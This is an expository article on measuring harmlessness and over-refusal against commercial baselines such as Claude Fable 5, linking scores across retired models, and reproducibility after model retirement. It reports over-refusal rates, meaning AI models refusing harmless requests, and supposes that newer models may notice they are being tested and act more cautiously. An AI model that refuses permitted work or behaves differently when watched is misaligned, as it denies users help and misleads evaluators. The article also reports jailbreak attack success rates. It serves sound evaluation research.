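The baseline's harmlessness score also depends on the provider's safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it offered only to vetted partners. Fable 5 had additional classifiers that flagged requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. At launch, Anthropic said that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

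How much the classifiers affect the score depends on the prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5, tested through the API, gave harmful answers to a broad set of harmful requests about 3.1% of the time. Mythos 5 without these safeguards did so 2.9% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On hacking tasks, however, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5%, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. A study would therefore mostly measure the model's own behaviour if it used general harmful requests, and mostly the classifiers if it used hacking requests.

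The same document shows how much the route matters:

| Route to Fable 5 | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| API, no system prompt | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| claude.ai, with its system prompt | 1.49% | 0.49% |

A new model with 2% harmful answers and 0.2% over-refusal would be less harmful than Fable 5 on the API but would refuse more harmless requests. It would be more harmful than Fable 5 on claude.ai but would refuse fewer harmless requests. Both comparisons are valid, but a reader can't tell from "as harmless as Fable 5" which one the group made.

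The group also has to decide how to score requests that the classifiers flag. In an invented example, it sends 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests to Fable 5. The classifiers flag 100 of the harmful requests and 20 of the harmless ones. Fable 5 gives harmful answers to 12 of the remaining 300 harmful requests and refuses two of the remaining 380 harmless ones. If the flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, it gives five more harmful answers and refuses one more harmless request.

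| Treatment of flagged requests | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked and counted as refusals | 12 of 400 (3.0%) | 22 of 400 (5.5%) |
| Answered by Opus 4.8 | 17 of 400 (4.3%) | 3 of 400 (0.8%) |
| Left out | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 2 of 380 (0.5%) |

If the group's own model gives 13 harmful answers and refuses nine harmless requests, it looks slightly more harmful than the baseline with blocking, but much less prone to over-refusal. If Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead, the group's model looks less harmful than the baseline but more prone to over-refusal. Leaving out the flagged requests comes closest to measuring Fable 5 itself. The group then has to drop the same requests from its own model's score, because the classifiers probably removed the most dangerous ones.

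Capability tests of Fable 5 had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged ones, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure.

### Patches under the same name

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, which cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). If the old classifier had blocked 40 of 400 harmless health questions, the new one might block about six. Fable 5's over-refusal rate from the classifier would then fall from 10% to 1.5%, and a model being compared with it that had a 5% rate would go from better than the baseline to worse. Opus 5 had also replaced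 Opus 4.8 as the model that answered flagged biology requests.

Patches can affect attack success too. Anthropic says it will quickly update its defences if someone publishes a way around the safeguards that works on most tasks. A well-known attack may therefore stop working on the commercial baseline but keep working on the open-weight model the group started from. A comparison that uses only published attacks partly measures how quickly the provider responds to them. Adding new, unpublished prompts and reporting their results separately would show how large this effect is.

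### How a user can tell which model answered

Anthropic's apps show a notice when the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. A tester who puts many prompts into one conversation could therefore get most of the answers from the wrong model. Starting a new conversation for each prompt avoids this. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

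By default, the API responds to a refused request with an empty answer instead of switching models. The response has the stop reason "refusal" and, usually, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that this counts as a normal response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. If the developer has enabled switching, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker showing where the switch happened. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the replacement model. Those responses lack the marker, but their model name and usage record still identify the replacement.

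The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes how its evaluation tool, Inspect, automatically records which model served each answer and counts the switches between models. By default, Inspect passes a refusal on for scoring like any other output. On a capability test, a refusal would typically score zero, the same as a wrong answer. On a harmlessness test, an empty answer could be mistaken for a model's careful decision to decline, although the model may never have seen the request.

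One of Fable 5's original safeguards made answers less effective, without telling the user, when it detected requests related to the development of advanced AI models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism from researchers, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. At a rate of 0.03%, a set of 400 ordinary prompts would probably have contained none that triggered the safeguard. But a set about building AI systems could have contained many, and the group would have recorded weaker answers without knowing why.

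### A reporting template

The template below uses the invented run against Fable 5, with blocked requests counted as refusals. The group set its margins before collecting any answers.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | On single requests in English, our model is at most 2 points worse than the baseline on each of the two rates |
| Baseline and route | claude-fable-5, Anthropic's API, 4 December 2026, no system prompt |
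| Provider's safeguards | Default classifiers on; switching to another model off; latest announced changes noted |
| Harmful requests | 400, written for this study and unpublished; types of harm and attack described in general terms |
| Harmless requests | 400, on the same subjects as the harmful ones |
| Threshold for harm | "Mildly harmful" or worse, with all ratings in the appendix |
| Harmful answers | Ours 13 (3.3%), baseline 12 (3.0%) |
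| Moderately harmful or worse | Ours 5, baseline 4 |
| Harmless requests refused | Ours 9 (2.3%), baseline 22 (5.5%), of which the provider's classifiers blocked 20 |
| Harmless requests answered only in part | Ours 11 (2.8%), baseline 6 (1.5%) |
| Blocked harmful requests | Ours 0, baseline 100 |
| Answers from another model | None; checked in the saved responses |
| Raters | The same three people for both models, with the answers mixed and the models' names hidden |
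| Difference in harmful answers | +0.3 points, 95% interval −2.2 to +2.7; shortfall of 2 points not ruled out |
| Difference in over-refusal | −3.3 points, 95% interval −5.9 to −0.6; within the margin |
| Conclusion | Fewer refusals of harmless requests than the baseline on this route; equal harmlessness not shown |

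## Measuring progress over years when the reference models retire

Suppose a research group trains a model with its alignment method in 2023 and another with an improved method in 2026. Each time, it gives the same test to its own model and to that year's leading commercial model. The scores in this example are invented.

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's model | 20 | 40 | +20 |
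| Leading commercial model | 50 | 75 | +25 |
| Gap | 30 | 35 | +5 |

The group's score doubled from 20 to 40, but its model fell further behind the commercial one. The doubling is absolute progress, which depends only on the group's work and on the test staying the same. The gap also depends on what a company did in those three years. It can shrink even if the group's method does not improve, when the newer commercial model does worse than its predecessor, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the tests by Ford and colleagues.

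Open-weight models show the same pattern in capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on a common scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 145.6 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. The best closed models in Epoch's data for those two months, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 153.5 and 159.4. Moonshot's models gained six points in five months but stayed about eight points behind the best closed models.

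A study should report both numbers, but absolute progress is harder to keep measuring. Researchers replace tests that become too easy or leak into training data, and by then the old commercial models may no longer be available to be tested on the replacements.

### Joining an old test to a new one

Exam boards have a similar problem, because they set new questions every year but want the grades to mean the same. They solve it by linking, which converts scores from one exam to the other using either questions that appear on both or people who take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the second approach, with language models as the shared test-takers.

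Suppose the group has kept three open-weight models and runs them on its 2023 test and on a harder one from 2026:

| Kept model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 32 |
| C | 60 | 44 |

The scores fit the line new = 1.2 × old − 28. A commercial model that scored 55 on the old test before it was retired would have scored about 38 on the new one. A 2026 model that scores 56 on the new test would have scored 70 on the old one. The progress between them is 15 points on the old scale or 18 on the new.

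If the group had kept only model B, it would have known that the new test was 18 points harder at that model's level, but not that the test also spreads models' scores further apart. The group would therefore have converted the 2026 model's score to 74 instead of 70.

Real tests can differ in this way too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares the results of seven systems on two versions of METR's test. On logarithmic scales, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.206, so a doubling on the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Anyone who continued the old series with results from the new version would mistake part of the change in the test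 for faster progress.

Seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. The 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which means a factor between 2.0 and 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take roughly 23 to 31 shared systems, if the scatter and the spread of scores stayed the same. The slope also depends on the choice of scale. For six models tested on both MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 on a log-odds scale but 1.98 on a logarithmic one.

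Linking also depends on several assumptions:

- **The shared models have not changed.** A silent update between the two tests would look like a difference in difficulty.
- **The shared questions have not leaked.** Suppose old models answer 50% of them correctly and new ones would honestly answer 60%. If a quarter of the questions have leaked and the new models get all of those right, their score is 0.75 × 60 + 25 = 70%, and the apparent progress doubles.
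- **Both tests measure the same thing.** MMLU-Pro has different answer options and demands more reasoning, so Costa treats that comparison as a stress test rather than a true link.
- **The shared models cover the range of interest.** *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that questions which no calibration model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty. A new model that solves some of them is clearly stronger, but the scale can't show by how much.

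*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that whenever benchmark maintainers revise a test, they run the same systems on the old and new versions, with paired tasks where possible. If those systems are closed models, the maintainers have to run them before the provider retires them.

### Adding questions without moving the old scores

If a benchmark keeps growing, its maintainers have to link it again and again. In April 2026 Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, proposed doing this with fixed-parameter calibration. It builds on item response theory, the standard statistical model of exam results. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

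P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a set of reference models on the first questions, and estimate all the difficulties together.
2. When new questions arrive, estimate their difficulties from models already on the scale, and leave the old difficulties as they were.
3. Estimate a new model's ability from whichever calibrated questions it has answered.

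For example, suppose an old model has an ability of 0.5 and correctly answers 27% of a batch of equally difficult new questions. The natural log of its odds, 27 to 73, is about −1, so the questions' difficulty is 1 above the model's ability, at 1.5. A 2026 model correctly answers 62% of them, so its ability is about 0.5 above their difficulty, at 2.0. The two models are therefore 1.5 units apart, even though the new one was never tested on the old questions.

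Published scores don't change under this method, which is convenient for a study that runs for years, but early mistakes also remain. If the reference models' training data included some of the first questions, those questions would permanently appear easier than they are, and the error would carry into every later batch.

New models can also score above the top of the scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) starts with a calibrated anchor set and generates more questions when a new model falls outside the range that the reference models covered. This extends the scale, but how accurately the new questions are placed on it depends on the models used to calibrate them.

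### How the Epoch Capabilities Index places retired models

Epoch AI does the opposite and recalculates everything together. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty wherever the same models have taken more than one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

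C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three from the scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Raw gaps can mislead because benchmarks differ in slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, but a model that rises from 140 to 150 gains 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Equal steps in capability also produce smaller gains near the top and bottom of any test. If the opening example's scores are percentages, the gap grows by 17% in raw points but only about 8% on a scale like Epoch's.

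Epoch can place a retired model on its index using only the model's old scores. The index includes any model with at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, which OpenAI has shut down, scores 126.0, with an interval from 121.5 to 134.0. GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. The intervals are far apart, so three years of progress are easy to see. But the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.8, and its interval overlaps with the March version's, so the index can't show whether GPT-4 got worse that spring.

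Models released years apart have often been tested on different benchmarks, so they are linked only indirectly, through the models released between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. A retired model can't be run on new benchmarks, so its own links to other models never become stronger.

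Because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, a model's score can shift slightly when other models get new results. Its *FAQ* adds that the two calibration points may change in future. A study that quotes an index score should therefore give the score's date and compare it only with scores from the same version of the index.

The index also inherits problems from its sources. Developers can choose which scores to publish, though Epoch reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Developers can also train towards popular benchmarks, which Epoch says can make the index overestimate some models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, did better on a programming benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that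 uses images.

### Chains of win rates

Many alignment studies report win rates instead of test scores. Once a 2022 model has retired, nobody can collect its answers to new prompts, but researchers may have already compared each year's model with the previous year's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they can then multiply the odds from those comparisons to estimate how often the latest model would beat the 2022 one. If each of the four models after 2022 beat its predecessor 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 at each link and 1.5⁴ = 5.06 overall, so the last model should beat the 2022 model about 84% of the time.

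Each link adds error. For a win rate p from n comparisons without ties, the logarithm of the odds has a standard error of

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

With 400 comparisons and a win rate of 50%, that is 1/√100 = 0.1. When the links' errors are independent, their squares add up, so a chain of L links has a standard error of 0.1 × √L. Converting back to win rates gives:

| Links | Standard error of the log-odds | 95% interval around a 50% win rate |
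|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 45% to 55% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 43% to 57% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 40% to 60% |
| 8 | 0.28 | 36% to 64% |

One link leaves an uncertainty of about 5 points either way, and four links leave about 10. Reducing that to 5 points with four links takes 1,600 comparisons per link, or 6,400 in total, while a direct comparison takes 400.

More comparisons don't remove a consistent bias. Suppose the judge favors long answers and each year's model gives slightly longer answers than the last, which adds 2 points to the newer model's win rate at every link. After four links, the newest model would appear to beat an equally good model from four years earlier by 58% to 42%.

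The chain also assumes that preferences are transitive. A judge might prefer B to A because B gives more detail, and C to B because C is friendlier, but prefer A to C because A makes fewer mistakes. A chain through B would predict that C beats A. Researchers can check for this by directly comparing some pairs of models that are far apart in the chain, as long as they still have both models or both sets of answers to the same prompts.

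Comparing every model with the same fixed reference shortens the chain between any two models to two comparisons, however many years separate them. But the reference has to suit all of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that very weak and very strong models make poor references, and that middling models gave the rankings closest to those from a full set of direct comparisons. A model that was middling in 2023 may lose nearly every comparison in 2026, and comparing two new models with it would then show little about which is better.

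*JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, compares each new model with 20 fixed opponents, rather than one, on 70 prompts, for a total of 1,400 judgments. Its scores remain comparable only while the opponents, the judge, the judge's prompt and settings, and the scoring software all stay the same. The fixed opponents are meant to avoid the drift of Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend on the current pool of players. A rating of 1200 may mean something else six months later, after stronger models have joined.

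Questions with known answers can also help keep a scale stable. *DualEval* (2026) combines such questions with preferences. In the one domain with only preferences, the results from two reward models (programs that score answers in place of people) had a correlation of just 0.25. *DualEval* attributes the better agreement in the other domains to the fixed questions. That is plausible, but the prompts in the preference-only domain were also more general, which may have made them harder to judge consistently.

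### Models withdrawn from Chatbot Arena

The best-known system of linked preferences is Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It calculates ratings from all the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, so readers can compare the ratings of two models that were never paired.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 243 public models on the leaderboard between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the operators had silently withdrawn 205 of them by cutting how often they appeared to almost zero. The official list of withdrawn models had only 47 entries. Withdrawal affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

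Withdrawing models can distort the ratings if users' prompts change over time. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D in 90% of contests on one kind of task but only 20% on another. The first 1,000 contests mostly use the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 mostly use the second. If D stays, its later wins make up for its early losses. If the site withdraws D halfway, only the early losses count. In the simulation, this left D and one other model too low in the ranking and the other two too high.

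Withdrawals can also break the network of comparisons. If models from 2023 have faced only each other, and so have models from 2026, no number of those votes can show how the two groups compare. The ratings have a definite solution only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. When Singh and colleagues simulated seven models with many of the pairings missing, four of the models were ranked in the wrong order.

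These simulations show how withdrawals can distort a ranking, but not how far the real ratings were off, because the researchers didn't have the site's complete data and chose the simulated win rates themselves. The real network could still be well connected through models that overlapped for a few months.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained several factual errors. It mainly objected to the claim that companies gain a lot by testing many private versions and publishing the best. It estimates that 50 such tests add about 11 rating points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Eleven points correspond to a win rate of less than 52%. Arena didn't list the count of withdrawn models among the errors. It said it would mark retired models explicitly. It also said that if more than ten versions had been in testing at once, it would label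 a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after its release. Marking retired models would show readers which ratings are no longer being updated, but it wouldn't restore the missing comparisons.

Even a well-connected network may not support fine distinctions. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model ranked first. They looked for the most influential votes, so a random loss of that size would rarely matter, but a lead of a few points is still poor evidence of a year's progress.

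### Linking alignment scores

An alignment index like Epoch AI's capabilities index would need benchmarks that broadly agree. Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 capability benchmarks, so models that do well on one tend to do well on the others.

Safety benchmarks agree much less. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the exam model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. A single factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. But both had a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

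The average score on the eight benchmarks would rise if a model refused more requests of every kind, because more of the benchmarks reward refusal than penalise it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

The size of the trade-off is uncertain. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and attack success in 21 open-weight models, whereas this study found a strong trade-off in 134 models, including closed ones. Differences in models, prompts and judges could all contribute to the conflicting results. The third factor is also doubtful, because the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight that detect refusals by matching phrases. Their scores may correlate partly because of this shared method.

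The same study offers a way to build links with few questions. Three sets of 25 questions recovered the three abilities with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94 on models the researchers had held back. A group could run such a set on every commercial model before it retires. But the researchers warn that the same questions may not stay informative for future models. They also tested all the models in a single study, so the results don't show whether the three abilities keep the same meaning over several years.

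*The Moving Target* (2026) follows models over time by testing successive releases of four open chat models on trust benchmarks. It measures how far a score for one release carries over to the next, but doesn't explain why scores change. The researchers had not kept the verdict on each question, so they couldn't check whether a new release failed the same questions as the old one. Anyone who wants to link scores later should keep those verdicts for every model, because they can't be recovered from an average.

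Even with a good link, it is hard to tell why alignment appears to have improved. A provider may have trained its model on published attacks or added a filter, or a newer model may notice that it is being tested and behave more cautiously. Ideas about what counts as harmful also change, and a "mildly harmful" answer from a more capable model could do more damage than one from a 2023 model.

A group can measure at least the effect of published prompts, if it has kept an old open-weight model. It writes fresh prompts of the same kinds and gives both sets to both models. These attack success rates are invented, but the first column matches the university group's earlier results:

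| | Prompts published in 2023 | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model from 2023 | 35% | 36% |
| The group's model from 2026 | 12% | 22% |

The old model does about equally well on both sets, which suggests that the fresh prompts are no harder. The attack success rate has fallen by 23 points on the published prompts but by only 14 on the fresh ones. The 9-point difference probably comes from training on the published prompts or similar ones. If a commercial model was retired before anyone wrote the fresh prompts, the group can report only its results on the published prompts.

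## Reproducing a comparison after the commercial model has been retired

Once a provider retires a commercial model, a reader who doubts a published comparison can no longer rerun it. For example, the safety study by Ford and colleagues gives two conflicting attack success rates for GPT-4o and two for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The obvious check would be to send the 726 prompts again, but Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025 and Sonnet 4.5, the newer Claude model in the study, on 30 November 2026. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December and the last GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027. After that, readers will be able to check which rates are right only by using the answers and ratings that the researchers saved.

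### Eighteen studies with published materials

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun studies that had used OpenAI's models. They began with 85 papers from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, but only 18 of those came with code and data that looked complete, and 13 of the 18 turned out to be unusable.

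The team repeated experiments from the remaining five studies up to 30 times each, for roughly $590 in total. The team counted an original result as reproducible if it fell within the range covering 95% of the new results. None of the five studies met this standard for every result.

| Task | Exact model version given? | Original results within the new range |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs between languages | No | None of 2 |
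| Summarising code | No | None |
| Writing text-search patterns | In the paper, but not in the code | 5 of 26 |
| Finding security flaws | No | About two-thirds |
| Parsing log files | Yes | 25 of 32, with the others close |

The largest drop was in program translation. The original study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs successfully, while the reruns ranged from 45.6% to 55.3%. For Go programs, the original figure was 85.5% and the reruns ranged from 50.1% to 54.5%. The original paper had said only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues used the June 2023 version. They also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either change could have lowered the score. The June version also tended to put formatting marks around its code, which made it fail Chen and colleagues' programming test, and the same could have happened here. Comparing the original answers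 with the new ones would show whether it did.

The result on code summaries is more worrying for anyone claiming that one method beats another. The study proposed a way of adding information about a program to the prompt. In the rerun, this still did slightly better than a simpler prompt for Java, but it now did worse than the simpler prompt for Python and PHP. Both prompts went to the same model, so a change of version can reverse a comparison between two methods as well as one between two models.

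Whether a result counts as reproduced also depends on how noisy it is. In the study of security flaws, one measure of precision ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, so the original 75.2% counted as reproduced. In the study of log files, an original score of 0.857 did not, because the lowest new score was 0.862, although few readers would care about half a percentage point. A group that repeats an alignment result should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, as it would when setting a non-inferiority margin.

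### Retired models, missing code and unnamed versions

Retired models were only one of the obstacles that Angermeir and colleagues met in the 18 studies. Some studies had several.

| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| The code did not specify the exact model version | 10 |
| Files were missing | 6 |
| Versions of software libraries were missing or in conflict | 6 |
| The code contained other errors | 5 |
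| OpenAI had retired a model | 5 |
| The instructions were incomplete | 4 |

Two of the five studies that used retired models also used a model that was still available, so the team could rerun part of each. The other three were among the 13 unusable studies, but each had at least one other problem, such as faulty code. Keeping every OpenAI model available would therefore probably not have made any of the 13 usable.

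Nobody outside OpenAI can rebuild GPT-4 once it is retired, whereas outsiders can rewrite a missing script from the paper's description or ask the researchers for it. (Angermeir and colleagues didn't ask, because they wanted to work independently.) A model version that a paper doesn't name can be just as hard to recover if the researchers no longer know which one they used. Eight of the original 85 papers named no particular model and referred only to "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

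A conference's quality badge gives little assurance that a paper's materials will remain usable. About half of the papers whose materials had earned a "reusable" badge no longer met the requirements a year later. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, similarly found from 640 papers that badges often show that materials exist but don't guarantee that they run.

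The reruns can no longer be repeated either. At least four of the five used gpt-4-0613 or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, both of which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on 23 October 2026.

### Retirement within two years of publication

In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured how soon after a paper's publication the models it used were retired. They used GPT-4o to identify the models used in biomedical papers from 61,077 abstracts published since 2022. The 50 most common models accounted for 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, and 77.7% of those mentions were of commercial models.

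In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. In 256 cases (2.9%), the provider had retired the model before publication. This was much more common for some models than for others. Of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, 57 appeared after its retirement.

The 41.6% is probably too low now. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected their dates in July 2026, they treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date, so none of the roughly 1,300 papers on it contributed to the total. OpenAI has since announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini will shut down in January 2027. If all the papers on these two models appeared less than two years before the shutdown, the share would be about 58%.

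An abstract may also name a model without its version, which hides the fact that some versions were retired earlier. The study treats GPT-3.5 Turbo as available until October 2026, but OpenAI shut down the model's March and June 2023 versions on 13 September 2024. If a 2025 paper relied on the June version, its experiments could no longer be rerun when it was published.

A study can't be rerun after its model's retirement date, but it may not have been reproducible before then either. In Angermeir and colleagues' sample, 64 of the 69 OpenAI studies were unfit for reproduction, mostly for reasons other than model retirement.

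Smaller hosts can withdraw models faster than OpenAI or Anthropic. For *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ran eight open models through one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026. The host withdrew four of them on 15 July, 34 days after the last measurement. By an audit in mid-August, ten of the 15 models named in the study had gone. Someone with the right hardware could still run the downloadable weights, but couldn't be sure of reproducing the host's setup.

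The withdrawals also left one of Sarkar's errors unresolved. In an early version of the study, Sarkar reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible through this host. Sarkar later noticed that the testing program timed out after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for a model that reasons at length before answering. By then the host had withdrawn the DeepSeek model, so Sarkar could only retract the finding and say that the cause was unknown.

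### Retirement dates of current baselines

None of these studies covers alignment research. The same retirement dates apply there, because alignment researchers use the same models from the same providers. The share of alignment studies with missing code or unnamed model versions may be higher or lower than in software engineering. Many alignment papers come out first as preprints, which gives readers more time to repeat the experiments before the model is retired than if the papers waited for a journal.

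These are the dates for some likely baselines in early December 2026:

| Model | Retirement |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 April 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not before 16 April 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not before 9 June 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not before 9 November 2027 |

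Anthropic's "not before" dates are the earliest dates on which it may retire a model. The one for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, and the model is still active. The university group can therefore expect Opus 4.7 to be available for its rerun in March. Wolfrath and colleagues list xAI's Grok 3 as retired on 15 May 2026 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as due to retire on 20 October.

OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so the program that sends the prompts can look it up before each run and a group doesn't have to check these pages by hand. Other hosts are also worth checking. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own retirement dates for Claude, so a model may stay available there longer than on Anthropic's API.

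Alignment researchers who fine-tune OpenAI's models could lose their own model and their baseline on the same day, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. A model that a group trained from GPT-4.1 will become unavailable on 14 January 2027, and the group can't download the weights. The group also won't be able to train a replacement through OpenAI's self-service, since existing customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January.

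### The withdrawal of Codex

Codex, a family of OpenAI programming models that included code-davinci-002, is the best-known case of a provider changing its mind about a retirement. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex on 23 March. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and called that a likely undercount. The announcement came midway through the lab sessions for *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), which recommends against using proprietary models for such work.

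OpenAI defended the decision by saying that Codex had always been a free, limited beta, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). That is a reasonable answer to a company that built a product on Codex, but a less reasonable one to researchers whose published results depended on it. After the complaints, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "we will continue to support it for researchers!"

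Researchers had to apply for access with a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. It offered access for a limited period but didn't say how long. OpenAI's list gives two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, which suggests the extended access lasted a little over nine months. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had set up the model on Microsoft's cloud before July 2023 could keep using it until 14 June 2024.

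The extra time let researchers finish studies that were under way, but it didn't keep older results reproducible. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) reports that the retirement of code-davinci-002 made the research team's own previous work hard to reproduce. Angermeir and colleagues couldn't repeat most of the code-summary study in their sample because that part had used the same model.

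### What each kind of archive permits

The university group found that 12% of its own model's answers were harmful, compared with 11% of the commercial model's. If another team wants to check this result in 2029, its options will depend on whether anyone has saved the commercial model's answers, kept the model running for some users, or stored its weights.

| Task in 2029 | Stored prompts and answers | Restricted access | Preserved weights, no access |
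|---|---|---|---|
| Check how the group scored the baseline's answers | Yes | Only if the answers survive too | No |
| Have a newer judge score the baseline | Yes | Yes, on new answers | No |
| Compare a 2029 model with the baseline on the old prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Test the baseline on new prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Try a new kind of attack on the baseline | No | Yes, if the provider allows it | No |

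Stored prompts and answers are the only kind of archive that researchers can create without the provider's help. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022), for example, researchers who had used Codex said they weren't sure that free access would last, and released all of its outputs along with their code. They did this about five months before OpenAI announced that it was retiring Codex.

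Stanford HELM (2024), a public project that evaluates language models, keeps the files from a set of safety tests on gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. OpenAI shut that model down on 13 September 2024, but a later HELM release includes files for it dated 19 September, with larger score files than before. The project probably calculated new scores from saved answers, which anyone can still do. Storage is not an obstacle, since HELM's files from a much bigger safety test of the same model total about 250 megabytes.

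Such archives are useful only if people can find them. In October 2026 someone asked on the OpenAI Developer Community forum for archived outputs and logs from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. A month later nobody had replied, although Stanford HELM had published such records two years earlier.

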